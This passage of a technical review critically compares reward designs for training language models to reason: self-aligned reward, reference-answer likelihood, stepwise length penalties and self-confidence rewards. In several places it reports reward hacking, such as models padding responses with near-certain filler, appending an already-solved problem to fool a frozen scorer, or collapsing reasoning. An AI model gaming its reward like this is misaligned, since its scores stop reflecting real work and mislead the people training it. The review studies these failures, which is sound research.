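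$$R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} v_t\Big), \qquad v_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $v_t$ measures how much the question raises the log-probability of token $t$. It is close to zero for tokens in a generic phrase like "let's go through this step by step".

Suppose a 50-token solution has 10 tokens with $v_t = 2$, so the question makes each of them about seven times as likely, and 40 tokens with $v_t = 0.1$. The average is 0.48 and the score is 0.38. A padded version adds 50 tokens of generic checking with $v_t = 0$, which halves the average to 0.24 and lowers the score to 0.21. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the paper's usual setting, the padding lowers the reward by about 0.03, while a wrong answer lowers it by 1.

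Ordinary GRPO would enlarge this small difference in any group where every answer is right, because it divides by the standard deviation. Han and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, which omits that division. In an earlier version of the paper, they say they chose it because ordinary GRPO can shorten responses unexpectedly when the reward includes an efficiency term. The division would have this effect because it cancels the penalty strength when every answer in a group is right.

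The formula separates necessary from unnecessary reasoning less cleanly than the example suggests. Once a response contains "16 − 3 =", the model can predict "13" about equally well with or without the question, so this token has a $v_t$ near zero. A necessary calculation can therefore score no better than filler. The reward favours text that depends directly on the question.

Han and colleagues checked the scores on six kinds of answer to 200 mathematics questions. Four kinds came from Qwen3-1.7B's own responses, which GPT-4o sorted into categories, and the two kinds without reasoning were synthetic. They computed the advantages with $\alpha = 1$, five times the weight used in training. The last column below converts their figures to $\alpha = 0.2$:

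| Kind of answer | Tokens | Correctness alone | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 144 | +0.50 | +1.15 | +0.63 |
| Correct but redundant | 236 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| Partly correct, wrong answer | 457 | −0.50 | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Completely wrong or irrelevant | 406 | −0.50 | −1.44 | −0.69 |
| Correct, no reasoning | 5 | +0.50 | −0.04 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, no reasoning | 5 | −0.50 | −0.68 | −0.54 |

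At the weight used in training, a correct answer without reasoning still gets a clearly positive advantage. The paper's conclusion that the reward penalizes such answers is therefore false at that weight, and it is barely true at $\alpha = 1$. At either weight, the reward favours concise answers over redundant ones and partly correct answers over irrelevant ones. But its self-aligned part is almost the same for redundant correct answers as for wrong answers that are partly correct, so it can't replace the answer key.

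### Results against length penalties

The main experiments train four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on about 23,000 mathematics questions. The comparison includes two length penalties, which Han and colleagues adapted from *O1-Pruner* and from Arora and Zanette. Unlike Arora and Zanette's penalty, the *O1-Pruner* version also applies to wrong responses, and it compares each response with the average length of its whole group. Both have a weight of 0.05. The table gives average accuracy and length over five mathematics benchmarks:

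| Model | Before training | Correctness only | *O1-Pruner* penalty | Arora–Zanette penalty | Self-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.5%, 825 | 53.4%, 763 | 52.6%, 572 | 52.1%, 667 | 54.1%, 602 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0%, 765 | 69.1%, 1,031 | 67.8%, 609 | 67.4%, 579 | 71.4%, 894 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2%, 850 | 45.9%, 448 | 40.6%, 393 | 40.8%, 375 | 46.2%, 368 |
| Gemma3-1B | 22.6%, 1,097 | 31.8%, 1,866 | 31.2%, 1,530 | 31.3%, 1,237 | 32.2%, 1,017 |

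With GRPO, self-aligned reward produced higher accuracy and shorter responses than training on correctness alone for all four models. The gains fall short of those claimed in the paper's text, which describes improvements over GRPO of at least 4% in accuracy and 30% in length. The table shows accuracy gains of 0.3 to 2.3 points and 13% to 45% fewer tokens. Han and colleagues also ran the experiment with PPO, where self-aligned reward shortened responses for all four models but raised accuracy for only two. Averaged over both algorithms, it shortened responses by about 31% and raised accuracy by about 3% in relative terms.

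With roughly 13,700 test questions, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of up to about 0.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. Only the 2.3-point gain on Qwen3-4B is much larger than that. Most of that gain comes from the two hardest benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 30.1% to 35.7% on a collection of 933 AIME questions and from 53.8% to 57.7% on NuminaMath, a set of competition problems.

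Other experiments in the paper suggest that self-aligned reward shortens responses more reliably than it improves accuracy. When Han and colleagues removed the term that penalizes drift from the original model, Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.3% with 560 tokens under self-aligned reward and 54.0% with 779 tokens under correctness alone. They also trained two vision-language models and tested them on the same text benchmarks. Gemma3-4B's responses got only 4% shorter and Qwen2-2B-VL's got 72% shorter, and both models scored slightly lower than with correctness alone.

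Self-aligned reward transferred unevenly to logic puzzles. It beat both length penalties in all eight combinations of model and puzzle set, and it beat training on correctness alone in five. Phi-3.5-mini was the main exception, scoring 10.2 points lower on LogicBench and 7.4 lower on ProntoQA than when trained on correctness alone. The trained model was also less accurate on both than before any training.

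One result does support the idea that self-aligned reward removes text selectively. GPT-4o labelled Qwen3-1.7B's responses for backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. The average frequency of these behaviours was 43.0% under self-aligned reward and 43.4% under correctness alone, compared with 40.6% and 41.2% under the length penalties. The reward adds little computation, because it needs only one more pass through the model, to get the response's perplexity without the question. Total training time for Qwen3-4B fell slightly, from 48.1 to 46.6 GPU-hours over the first 200 steps, because shorter responses take less time to generate.

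### Is the frontier better?

At the weights in the table, self-aligned reward dominates both length penalties for Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma3-1B, and one of the two for Qwen3-1.7B. It dominates neither for Qwen3-4B, where the model trained with it is 3.7 to 4.0 points more accurate than those trained with the length penalties but uses about 50% more tokens. For that model, the paper's accuracy-efficiency score, which gives accuracy a weight of 5, is slightly higher for both length penalties (1.59 and 1.60, against 1.56).

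Showing that one reward has a better frontier than another requires comparing them at several weights, which few papers on reasoning length do. Han and colleagues also trained models at weights from 0.1 to 0.3 for self-aligned reward and from 0.01 to 0.15 for the length penalties. In their plots, the curve for self-aligned reward lies above and to the right of both other curves for all four models. Most of the models trained with length penalties were less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone, while those trained with self-aligned reward were more accurate.

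The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and its baselines are adapted versions of two early penalty designs. Later designs such as CARE preserved accuracy much better in their own experiments, as did penalties combined with a better optimizer in *DLER*.

The starting models are a bigger limitation. None of them averages more than about 1,900 tokens even after training on correctness, whereas reasoning models like R1-Distill average around 10,000 on similar benchmarks. The incentive to be brief should weaken at such lengths. In the earlier example, the $v_t$ values of the 50-token solution sum to 24. If a 10,000-token response had the same sum, its score would be 0.0024. Cutting it to 5,000 tokens would raise the score to 0.0048, which at $\alpha = 0.2$ adds 0.0005 to the reward. Real responses would probably have a larger sum,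 since they keep referring to the question, but an average over thousands of mostly neutral tokens will still be small. So it's unclear whether self-aligned reward would shorten responses much for the models that most need it, unless the training algorithm rescaled the differences.

### All three signals on one model

Han and colleagues also replaced parts of the reward for Qwen3-4B. Their confidence reward is the response's average log-probability. With the length penalties from the main experiment included, the results cover all three signals:

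| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.0% | 765 |
| Correctness | 69.1% | 1,031 |
| Confidence alone | 55.5% | 1,229 |
| Self-aligned alone | 21.0% | 84 |
| Correctness and *O1-Pruner* penalty | 67.8% | 609 |
| Correctness and Arora–Zanette penalty | 67.4% | 579 |
| Correctness and confidence | 69.9% | 936 |
| Correctness and self-aligned | 71.4% | 894 |

Without the answer key, both of the model's own signals do badly. Confidence alone makes responses 61% longer and adds only 2.4 points. Self-aligned reward alone makes responses collapse to 74 to 102 tokens on every benchmark, from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. In the earlier version, Han and colleagues suspect reward hacking. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if the response is certain given the question and impossible without it. A response that mostly repeats distinctive wording from the question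 would score closer to that maximum, while adding reasoning would lower the score.

When combined with the correctness reward, self-aligned reward gives 1.6 points more accuracy than confidence and uses 5% fewer tokens. Adding confidence to correctness still gives about two thirds of self-aligned reward's token savings and a third of its accuracy gain. Comparing perplexity with and without the question therefore accounts for only part of self-aligned reward's improvement over plain GRPO.

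The earlier version's abstract claims a better trade-off than rewards based on length or self-confidence. The published abstract no longer mentions self-confidence. The comparison with self-confidence wouldn't support a claim about frontiers, because it covers only one model and one weight. The same $\alpha$ also doesn't make the two rewards equally strong, because they are on different scales.

### Rewarding the likelihood of the reference answer

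Self-aligned reward still depends on a program that can check the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues dropped the checker and rewarded each chain of thought by how likely it made the reference answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics questions with short answers. For each question, they sampled 32 chains of thought of up to 1,024 tokens each. They subtracted the average reward of the other 31 from each chain's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

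Each table cell lists, in order, accuracy with greedy decoding (always picking the most probable token), accuracy when sampling from the model's probabilities, and the average length of the chain of thought. All figures are averages over two training seeds.

| Model and questions | Correctness reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7%, 41.4%, 321 | 44.2%, 41.4%, 314 | 43.3%, 34.7%, 299 |
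| Qwen, MATH | 55.9%, 55.4%, 452 | 56.5%, 53.3%, 429 | 56.8%, 44.2%, 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6%, 28.5%, 295 | 31.8%, 28.5%, 340 | 32.4%, 18.0%, 437 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3%, 38.6%, 454 | 38.7%, 36.8%, 481 | 37.9%, 25.8%, 533 |

Under greedy decoding, both likelihood rewards do about as well as the correctness reward or slightly better. Under sampling, the log-probability reward falls behind by 7 to 13 points. The logarithm penalizes confident errors, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over alternatives, greedy decoding always picks the right answer, but sampling picks it only 60% of the time.

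Training with log-probability makes the model more cautious, which also makes it much better at predicting reference answers. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity of the reference answers was 2.2 after this training and 13.9 after training with the correctness reward. The caution doesn't add errors for someone who takes the most probable answer, but it does for someone who samples one answer.

Neither likelihood reward reliably shortens the reasoning on these questions. Compared with the correctness reward, log-probability produced chains of thought that were 7% and 16% shorter on MATH but 48% and 17% longer on DeepScaleR. The chains of thought shortened temporarily during training under log-probability, but not under plain probability.

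### VeriFree, RLPR, NOVER and JEPO

Several methods from 2025 use variants of the same reward. VeriFree uses the plain probability in the table. RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, which matched the others under greedy decoding and fell between probability and log-probability under sampling. NOVER's reward is based on the geometric mean of the reference answer's per-token perplexities; they describe it but didn't test it.

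JEPO scores a whole group of chains of thought at once. If the chains give the reference answer the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_G$, the group's score is the logarithm of their average:

$$\log\Big(\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_G}{G}\Big)$$

Each chain's advantage is the group's score minus the score of the group without that chain. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm reduces the penalty for a single failure. If two chains give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the average of their logarithms is −3.5, but the logarithm of their average is only −0.8. With groups of four, JEPO's sampled accuracy was about 4 to 6 points higher than the log-probability reward's in all four settings, although still lower than the correctness reward's. Greedy accuracy showed no consistent difference, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't think the extra complexity is worth it.

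### Long proofs

Likelihood rewards are attractive because they also work where no program can check the answer. To test this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on about 50,000 theorem proofs from NuminaMath and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. Their baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the reference answer directly after the question, with no chain of thought.

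On the proofs, Llama's chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9 under the log-probability reward, and Qwen's shrank from 226 to 5. About five of the remaining tokens are formatting, so almost no reasoning was left. The perplexity of the reference proofs was the same as after supervised fine-tuning, at 3.04 for Llama and 2.77 for Qwen. On Alpaca, the chains shrank to between 14 and 17 tokens, and perplexity was again the same as after supervised fine-tuning.

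The other rewards did no better. With plain probability as the reward, Llama's chain of thought on proofs stayed at 470 tokens, but only because the probability of a whole proof is so close to zero that the model learned almost nothing. Average probability led to chains of 9 to 15 tokens on both datasets. JEPO left Llama with 34-token chains on proofs, which did not help perplexity.

All these comparisons measure how well the model predicts a given proof. They don't show whether it writes correct proofs of its own, so reasoning might have helped in ways that the experiment couldn't detect.

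### Why the chain of thought disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a cause for the initial drop. They sampled 1,000 chains of thought from the untrained Llama for each of 100 problems and correlated length with the log-probability of the reference answer. Within a single question, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer chains, both on MATH and on the proofs. Pooled over the proof questions, the correlation was slightly positive, but only the correlation within questions matters for this kind of training. When they used probability instead of log-probability on MATH, the correlation within questions was slightly positive, which fits the lack of shortening there.

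This explains why training starts to shorten the chains, but not why they never recover on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

1. They strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The chains stayed longer, but the reference answers became less likely.
2. They added a penalty for each token by which a chain of thought fell short of a minimum of between 100 and 500 tokens. They set its size so that it would roughly offset what the model gained from shortening in the first 40 steps. The outcome was the same as with the drift penalty.
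3. They gave the model a warm start. The original model predicts a proof better directly after the question than after its own chain of thought, so they first trained it to write reference answers after chains it had generated. In later training with likelihood rewards, the chains settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

The warm start is the most informative of the three because it shows that unfamiliarity with chains of thought causes part of the shrinkage and that keeping the reasoning brought no measurable benefit.

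Two further explanations remain untested. Long chains may take longer to train because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. JEPO's original experiments give this some support, since JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training. But slow learning alone wouldn't explain why plain probability causes no dip on short answers. Alternatively, a long answer may give the model time to reason internally as it processes the answer's tokens, without writing anything beforehand.

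A simpler reason may also be that the reward scores each token of the reference proof given the proof's earlier tokens. After the first few lines, the proof itself supplies most of the reasoning that a chain of thought could have added. A short answer like "408" provides no such help. If this is right, the likelihood of a long reference text is a poor measure of how useful the chain of thought was, whatever the training budget.

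*OPERA* (2026) reports a more positive result for perplexity on open-ended tasks. It first trains the model on reasoning examples selected by perplexity, then uses a perplexity-based reward. This reward clearly outperformed a rubric-based reward and, according to the paper, preserves the depth of the reasoning. Because the baseline was another reward, the result doesn't show that the reasoning beats supervised fine-tuning on the same answers.

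### Using likelihood to decide which steps to cut

Answer likelihood can also be measured partway through a response, which shows where the model makes progress. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses this to distribute a length penalty over the steps of a response. The method works as follows:

1. Split the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps.
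2. After each step $k$, compute $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token of the reference answer. The value before any reasoning is $\ell_0$.
3. Reward the step for any improvement on the best value so far: $\Delta_k = \max(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j)$.
4. If the response's length $L$ exceeds the median length $L_{\text{target}}$ of the correct responses in its group, compute a total penalty $P = \lambda\,(L - L_{\text{target}})/L_{\text{target}}$.
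5. Divide the penalty among the steps with weights $w_k$ proportional to $\exp(-(\ell_k - \ell_{k-1})/\tau)$, so that steps with smaller gains bear more of it. The constant $\tau$ controls how uneven the division is.

Each step's reward is then $r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k$. For an example, take a correct response of 1,400 tokens in a group with a target of 1,000, and set $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to 1. The total penalty is 0.4. Suppose $\ell_0$ is −3.0:

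| Step | $\ell_k$ after the step | Gain $\Delta_k$ | Share of penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: restates the problem | −2.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2: finds the key idea | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 2.29 |
| 3: repeats the result | −0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 4: considers an alternative | −0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The calculation in step 2 earns credit even if it follows entirely from the response's own text, whereas self-aligned reward would not credit it. During training, the step rewards are normalized, and each token receives the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later steps. This sum is used only for correct responses, with a weight of 0.3 alongside the ordinary correctness advantage.

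Each token's reward includes the rewards from later steps, so tokens in step 1 share the credit for the breakthrough in step 2. Before normalization, the sums for the four steps are 2.10, 2.01, −0.28 and −0.15. The method therefore probably cuts more text after the breakthrough than before it.

The paper tested the assumption behind the method by deleting one late step from each of 570 correct responses and letting the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when the deleted step had a high gain, 5.5 points when it was chosen at random, and 1.3 points when it had a low gain. Low-gain steps were mostly dispensable in these responses, but checking was least likely to be needed in responses that ended correctly. A check that confirms a correct result adds little to the answer's likelihood, so the method penalizes it, even though the habit of checking may prevent errors elsewhere.

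To find out what each part contributes, the paper trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Correctness, penalty on the whole response | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Step rewards only, no penalty | 40.9% | 5,205 |
| Correctness and step rewards, no penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
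| Correctness and step rewards, penalty divided equally | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Correctness and step rewards, penalty divided by gain | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Allocating the penalty according to likelihood gain rather than equally reduced token use by 21% at about the same accuracy, which is the clearest evidence that likelihood gains help direct the penalty. Most of the accuracy improvement also appeared without any penalty. It may come from rewarding progress or from reinforcement learning in general, and the comparison can't separate the two because it has no run with the correctness reward alone.

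The experiment on Qwen3-14B does include a run trained on correctness alone. Over five benchmarks, that run reached 77.4% accuracy with 6,975 tokens, while the stepwise method reached 77.6% with 4,324. LASER-D and a variant of it, both retrained for the paper on the same model, scored 74.8% with 5,462 tokens and 76.8% with 4,730. So on this stronger model, the stepwise method's benefit was almost entirely in length, with 38% fewer tokens than correctness alone at about the same accuracy.

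The method's accuracy depends on how it divides the text into steps. On MATH-500, accuracy was 86.5% with 350-token steps, 83.6% with 150-token steps, and 79.3% with single-sentence steps. A short step seldom changes the answer's likelihood by itself, so the method penalizes parts of an argument that only help in combination. Accuracy also dropped noticeably when the weight on the step rewards exceeded about 0.4, most of all on AIME, where long solutions are most often necessary. The method also needs a reference answer that the model can score after every step. For programming tasks, which have no single correct text, the paper substitutes items such as function signatures or final outputs. It does not cover fully open-ended tasks.

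## Training experiments with self-confidence rewards

Several papers in 2025 reported that self-confidence rewards worked nearly as well as checking answers, but in longer experiments in 2026, models trained on these rewards usually deteriorated.

### The early results

Intuitor is the best documented of the early methods. Zhao and colleagues replaced the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty and trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with seven responses per question for the two smaller models. The table gives accuracy in percent. LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests predicting a given program's output.

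| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | before training | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | correctness | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B | self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| 3B | before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 3B | correctness | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| 3B | self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 7B | before training | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
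| 7B | correctness | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| 7B | self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |

The paper's claim that Intuitor matches GRPO in mathematics holds for the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the two smaller models scored 2.4 to 3.6 points lower with Intuitor than with the correctness reward.

Some of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so any training that stopped this would have raised its score greatly.

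The 3-billion-parameter model's gain in programming after training only on mathematics is harder to dismiss, but it depended on a penalty for drifting from the original model. LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 9.3% before training to 15.3% with a penalty weight of 0.005 and 13.0% with 0.01, but fell to 8.1% without the penalty.

Intuitor didn't shorten responses. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with it wrote longer responses than the one trained with the correctness reward, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as more detailed reasoning. The training runs were short. With 128 problems per update, one pass over the training set takes about 58 updates.

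*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduced RENT, which rewards low token entropy, and *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) introduced RLSC, which rewards sequence probability. Jin and colleagues note that early results for confidence rewards came mainly from mathematics. RENT's experiments also focused on training a model on the same questions it has to answer, where collapse turned out to be less likely.

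### Frozen and updating scorers

A confidence reward can use the probabilities of the current model or those of a frozen copy. Zhao and colleagues compared the two with self-certainty as the reward. When the frozen copy did the scoring, the model learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The copy gave that text high self-certainty, which raised the average for the whole response. Response length rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model did the scoring.

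Zhao and colleagues conclude that an updating scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their results with larger models suggest otherwise. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, and Intuitor with an updating scorer made this worse. They stopped this behavior by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 responses per question. An updating scorer can reinforce unwanted behavior because training on text raises the model's confidence in that text.

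Using the reward only to rank responses also matters. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues maximized self-certainty directly, using its negative as the loss, and accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. This is probably because direct optimization can sharpen the token probabilities at every position without improving what the model writes, whereas GRPO uses self-certainty only to choose which responses to reinforce.

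Other confidence rewards did worse in the same set-up. Token entropy made the 1.5-billion-parameter model repeat a single character whatever the prompt. On the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, then declined steadily as responses grew longer. Summed log-probability quickly shortened responses and averaged log-probability lengthened them, as their formulas suggest. Accuracy fell in both cases.

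### Five rewards on one model

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He and colleagues compared five rewards after tuning each separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, usually with eight responses per question, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

Sequence probability as a reward led to very short answers, while token entropy and average log-probability led to repetitive padding. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass over the data (about 265 updates).

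Early results with majority voting can mislead. At first, training with it matched or beat training with the answer key on all three tests. Accuracy later fell because more and more of the majority answers were wrong, but the reward kept rising, and someone without an answer key would have seen only the reward.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the drift penalty, the number of responses per question and the size of each update. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. With majority voting, runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into single-question updates caused collapse within 20 steps. They attribute this to rewards that are out of date by the time the model trains on them. But this setting also makes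 64 updates per batch, or 1,280 in 20 steps, so the model may have gone through the same decline in fewer steps.

They then combined the most stable settings in a longer run, which still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. The paper doesn't specify that run's reward, although the surrounding experiments use majority voting.

Self-certainty was a partial exception. It was insensitive to the number of responses and the size of updates, and with a drift penalty it didn't collapse in the tuning runs. But it improved accuracy very little, so it may have been stable partly because it changed the model less.

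How long training stays stable also depends on the starting model. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the collapse step to choose which model to train, a test that uses 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The test requires an answer key, contrary to their claim, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones.

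### Training on one problem, or a few

To test whether rewarding confidence corrects errors or only entrenches existing answers, He and colleagues trained 25 copies of the model, each on one problem from MATH500. The reward was average log-probability, and each run made 100 passes over its problem. They then checked each copy's answer when it always picked the most probable token.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more certain of that answer without changing whether it was correct. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the most confident of the eight sampled responses was usually correct. This fits the sharpening theorem's account that training amplifies the model's existing preferences.

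Sharpening on one problem can help on another. He et al. trained a model on six problems for which its most confident response was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Its answers to the same two problems had also become correct in the single-problem runs, so the model already tended towards the right answer on both. The experiment doesn't show that training on errors helps on problems in general.

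Training on small sets also avoided collapse. Over 600 steps of majority voting, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more ended in falling accuracy. He et al. repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems with three seeds. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and the model trained on 512 problems did drift about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

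The most extreme test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. Training on those wrong answers still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The model can't have improved by learning correct solutions. It may have learned to finish its responses in the expected format, or just to choose its more probable tokens more often.

### Programming problems

Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, sampling 16 responses per problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They compared a correctness reward, based on running the programs against tests, with four averaged confidence rewards, including probability disparity (the gap between the two most likely tokens).

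Under the confidence rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 in 100 steps, while responses under the correctness reward still had about 5,300 tokens at that point. The confidence rewards also reduced the share of reasoning words by more than half and increased repetition at least 17-fold. Under the correctness reward, the share of reasoning words fell only slightly.

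The correctness reward reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench v5 at step 100. The confidence rewards did about as well at first, then fell behind:

| Reward | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) | 607 |
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) | about 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) | about 8,000 |
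| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) | about 8,180 |

The last column probably shows a later stage of the runs that produced short responses at step 100, since the settings are the same and the peak accuracies match. This would explain why the two results seem inconsistent. If so, three of the four models first dropped their reasoning and later filled their responses up to the length limit with text they could predict almost perfectly. The long responses receive a higher reward. Under average log-probability, the mean negative log-probability per token was between 0.10 and 0.21 in the short responses at step 100 and about 0.006 in the long ones at the end.

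Jin and colleagues instead link the direction of collapse to the number of responses per question, since runs with 8 or 12 ended with short responses. The number of training steps could explain at least part of this, because the self-certainty runs with 8 and 12 responses lasted only 70 to 80 steps. Results from other settings are consistent with this explanation. A drift penalty, which slows training, left responses short, while making three passes over each batch instead of one lengthened the token-entropy model's responses to 8,174 tokens.

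### Why an average shortened the responses

Shortening a response raises the model's average certainty only if the model was less certain of the deleted tokens than of the rest. This is likely when reasoning is cut from a response that ends with a program, because there are more choices in how to write the reasoning, and the programming language's syntax determines much of the program.

Suppose a response has 6,800 reasoning tokens with a self-certainty of 23 and 500 program tokens with a self-certainty of 33. Its average self-certainty per token is 23.7. If the model keeps the program but only 300 tokens of reasoning, the average rises to 29.3. In Jin and colleagues' runs, self-certainty started at 23.8 and ended between 30.6 and 36.2, so dropping the reasoning could account for much of the rise.

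The starting model also matters. Jin and colleagues' model already wrote close to the token limit, so it had little room to pad its responses. Zhao and colleagues started from base models that wrote much less, and He and colleagues also used a base model, with a limit of 7,168 tokens. Those base models could more easily raise their reward by writing longer responses. This explains most of the difference between the studies, but not all of it, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which isn't trained to write long chains of thought, also shortened its responses in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

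The task may also matter. R1-Distill-1.5B's responses shrank under all four confidence rewards on programming, but the model stayed stable when He and colleagues trained it on mathematics with majority voting. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so deleting uncertain reasoning doesn't raise the reward unless it changes that answer. No published run separates the effect of the task from that of the reward.

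Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite effect even on programming problems, where their model first learned to write valid programs and then began to add reasoning before them. Their base model did little reasoning, so it had no long chain of thought to lose. The run also used a drift penalty, and its 50 updates gave the model little time to lose the reasoning it had.

### Do the early gains come from confidence?

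Jin and colleagues also tried a random reward. R1-Distill-1.5B, trained with this reward and a limit of 16,000 tokens, scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 14.5% for the best confidence reward and 18.5% for the correctness reward. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the random reward beat all four confidence rewards. If the random reward left the model roughly unchanged, the confidence rewards made it worse.

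In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a random reward severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, possibly because their stated learning rate was 30 times higher than Jin and colleagues'. Self-certainty clearly did better than the random reward in that setting.

In one result that favours confidence, Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5 after training with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% after training on the same programming problems with the correctness reward. The advantage disappeared on LiveCodeBench v6, where self-certainty scored 26.3% and correctness 26.5%, and correctness was ahead by 1.8 points on AIME 2024. Jin and colleagues suggest that larger models can use confidence more effectively, but the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed.

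A more modest use of self-confidence rewards is as a warm-up before training on correctness. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with self-certainty and then one with correctness, and it reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correctness. With one run each on a 500-question test, that gap could be due to chance. Jin and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from a warm-up. Forty steps of correctness training brought their model to 15.1% after 50 steps of self-certainty training, but only to 12.0% after 105. A short warm-up might still save some of the work of writing tests, if it ends early enough.

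### Why a mostly correct signal can still fail

The review *Checking the Checkers* helps explain why a reward that initially agrees with correctness can still ruin a model. It distinguishes random reward errors from errors a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment it cites, researchers reversed the reward on a random 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

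A confidence reward makes errors of the harmful kind. The model can learn to produce confident wrong answers, and each update makes them more common. Jin and colleagues saw the result in the scores themselves. After training on self-certainty, both correct and wrong programs had higher confidence than before, and confidence separated them less well than it did in a model trained on correctness. (Zhao and colleagues found the reverse on MATH500, where the Intuitor model separated right from wrong best, but after much less training.)

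Methods that keep an answer key avoid this, as long as confidence can't outweigh correctness.

### Confidence as a weight on correctness

Zhao and colleagues combined the two signals by computing one GRPO advantage from correctness and another from self-certainty, then averaging them. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 63.2% on MATH500, compared with 83.6% and 63.6% when trained on correctness alone.

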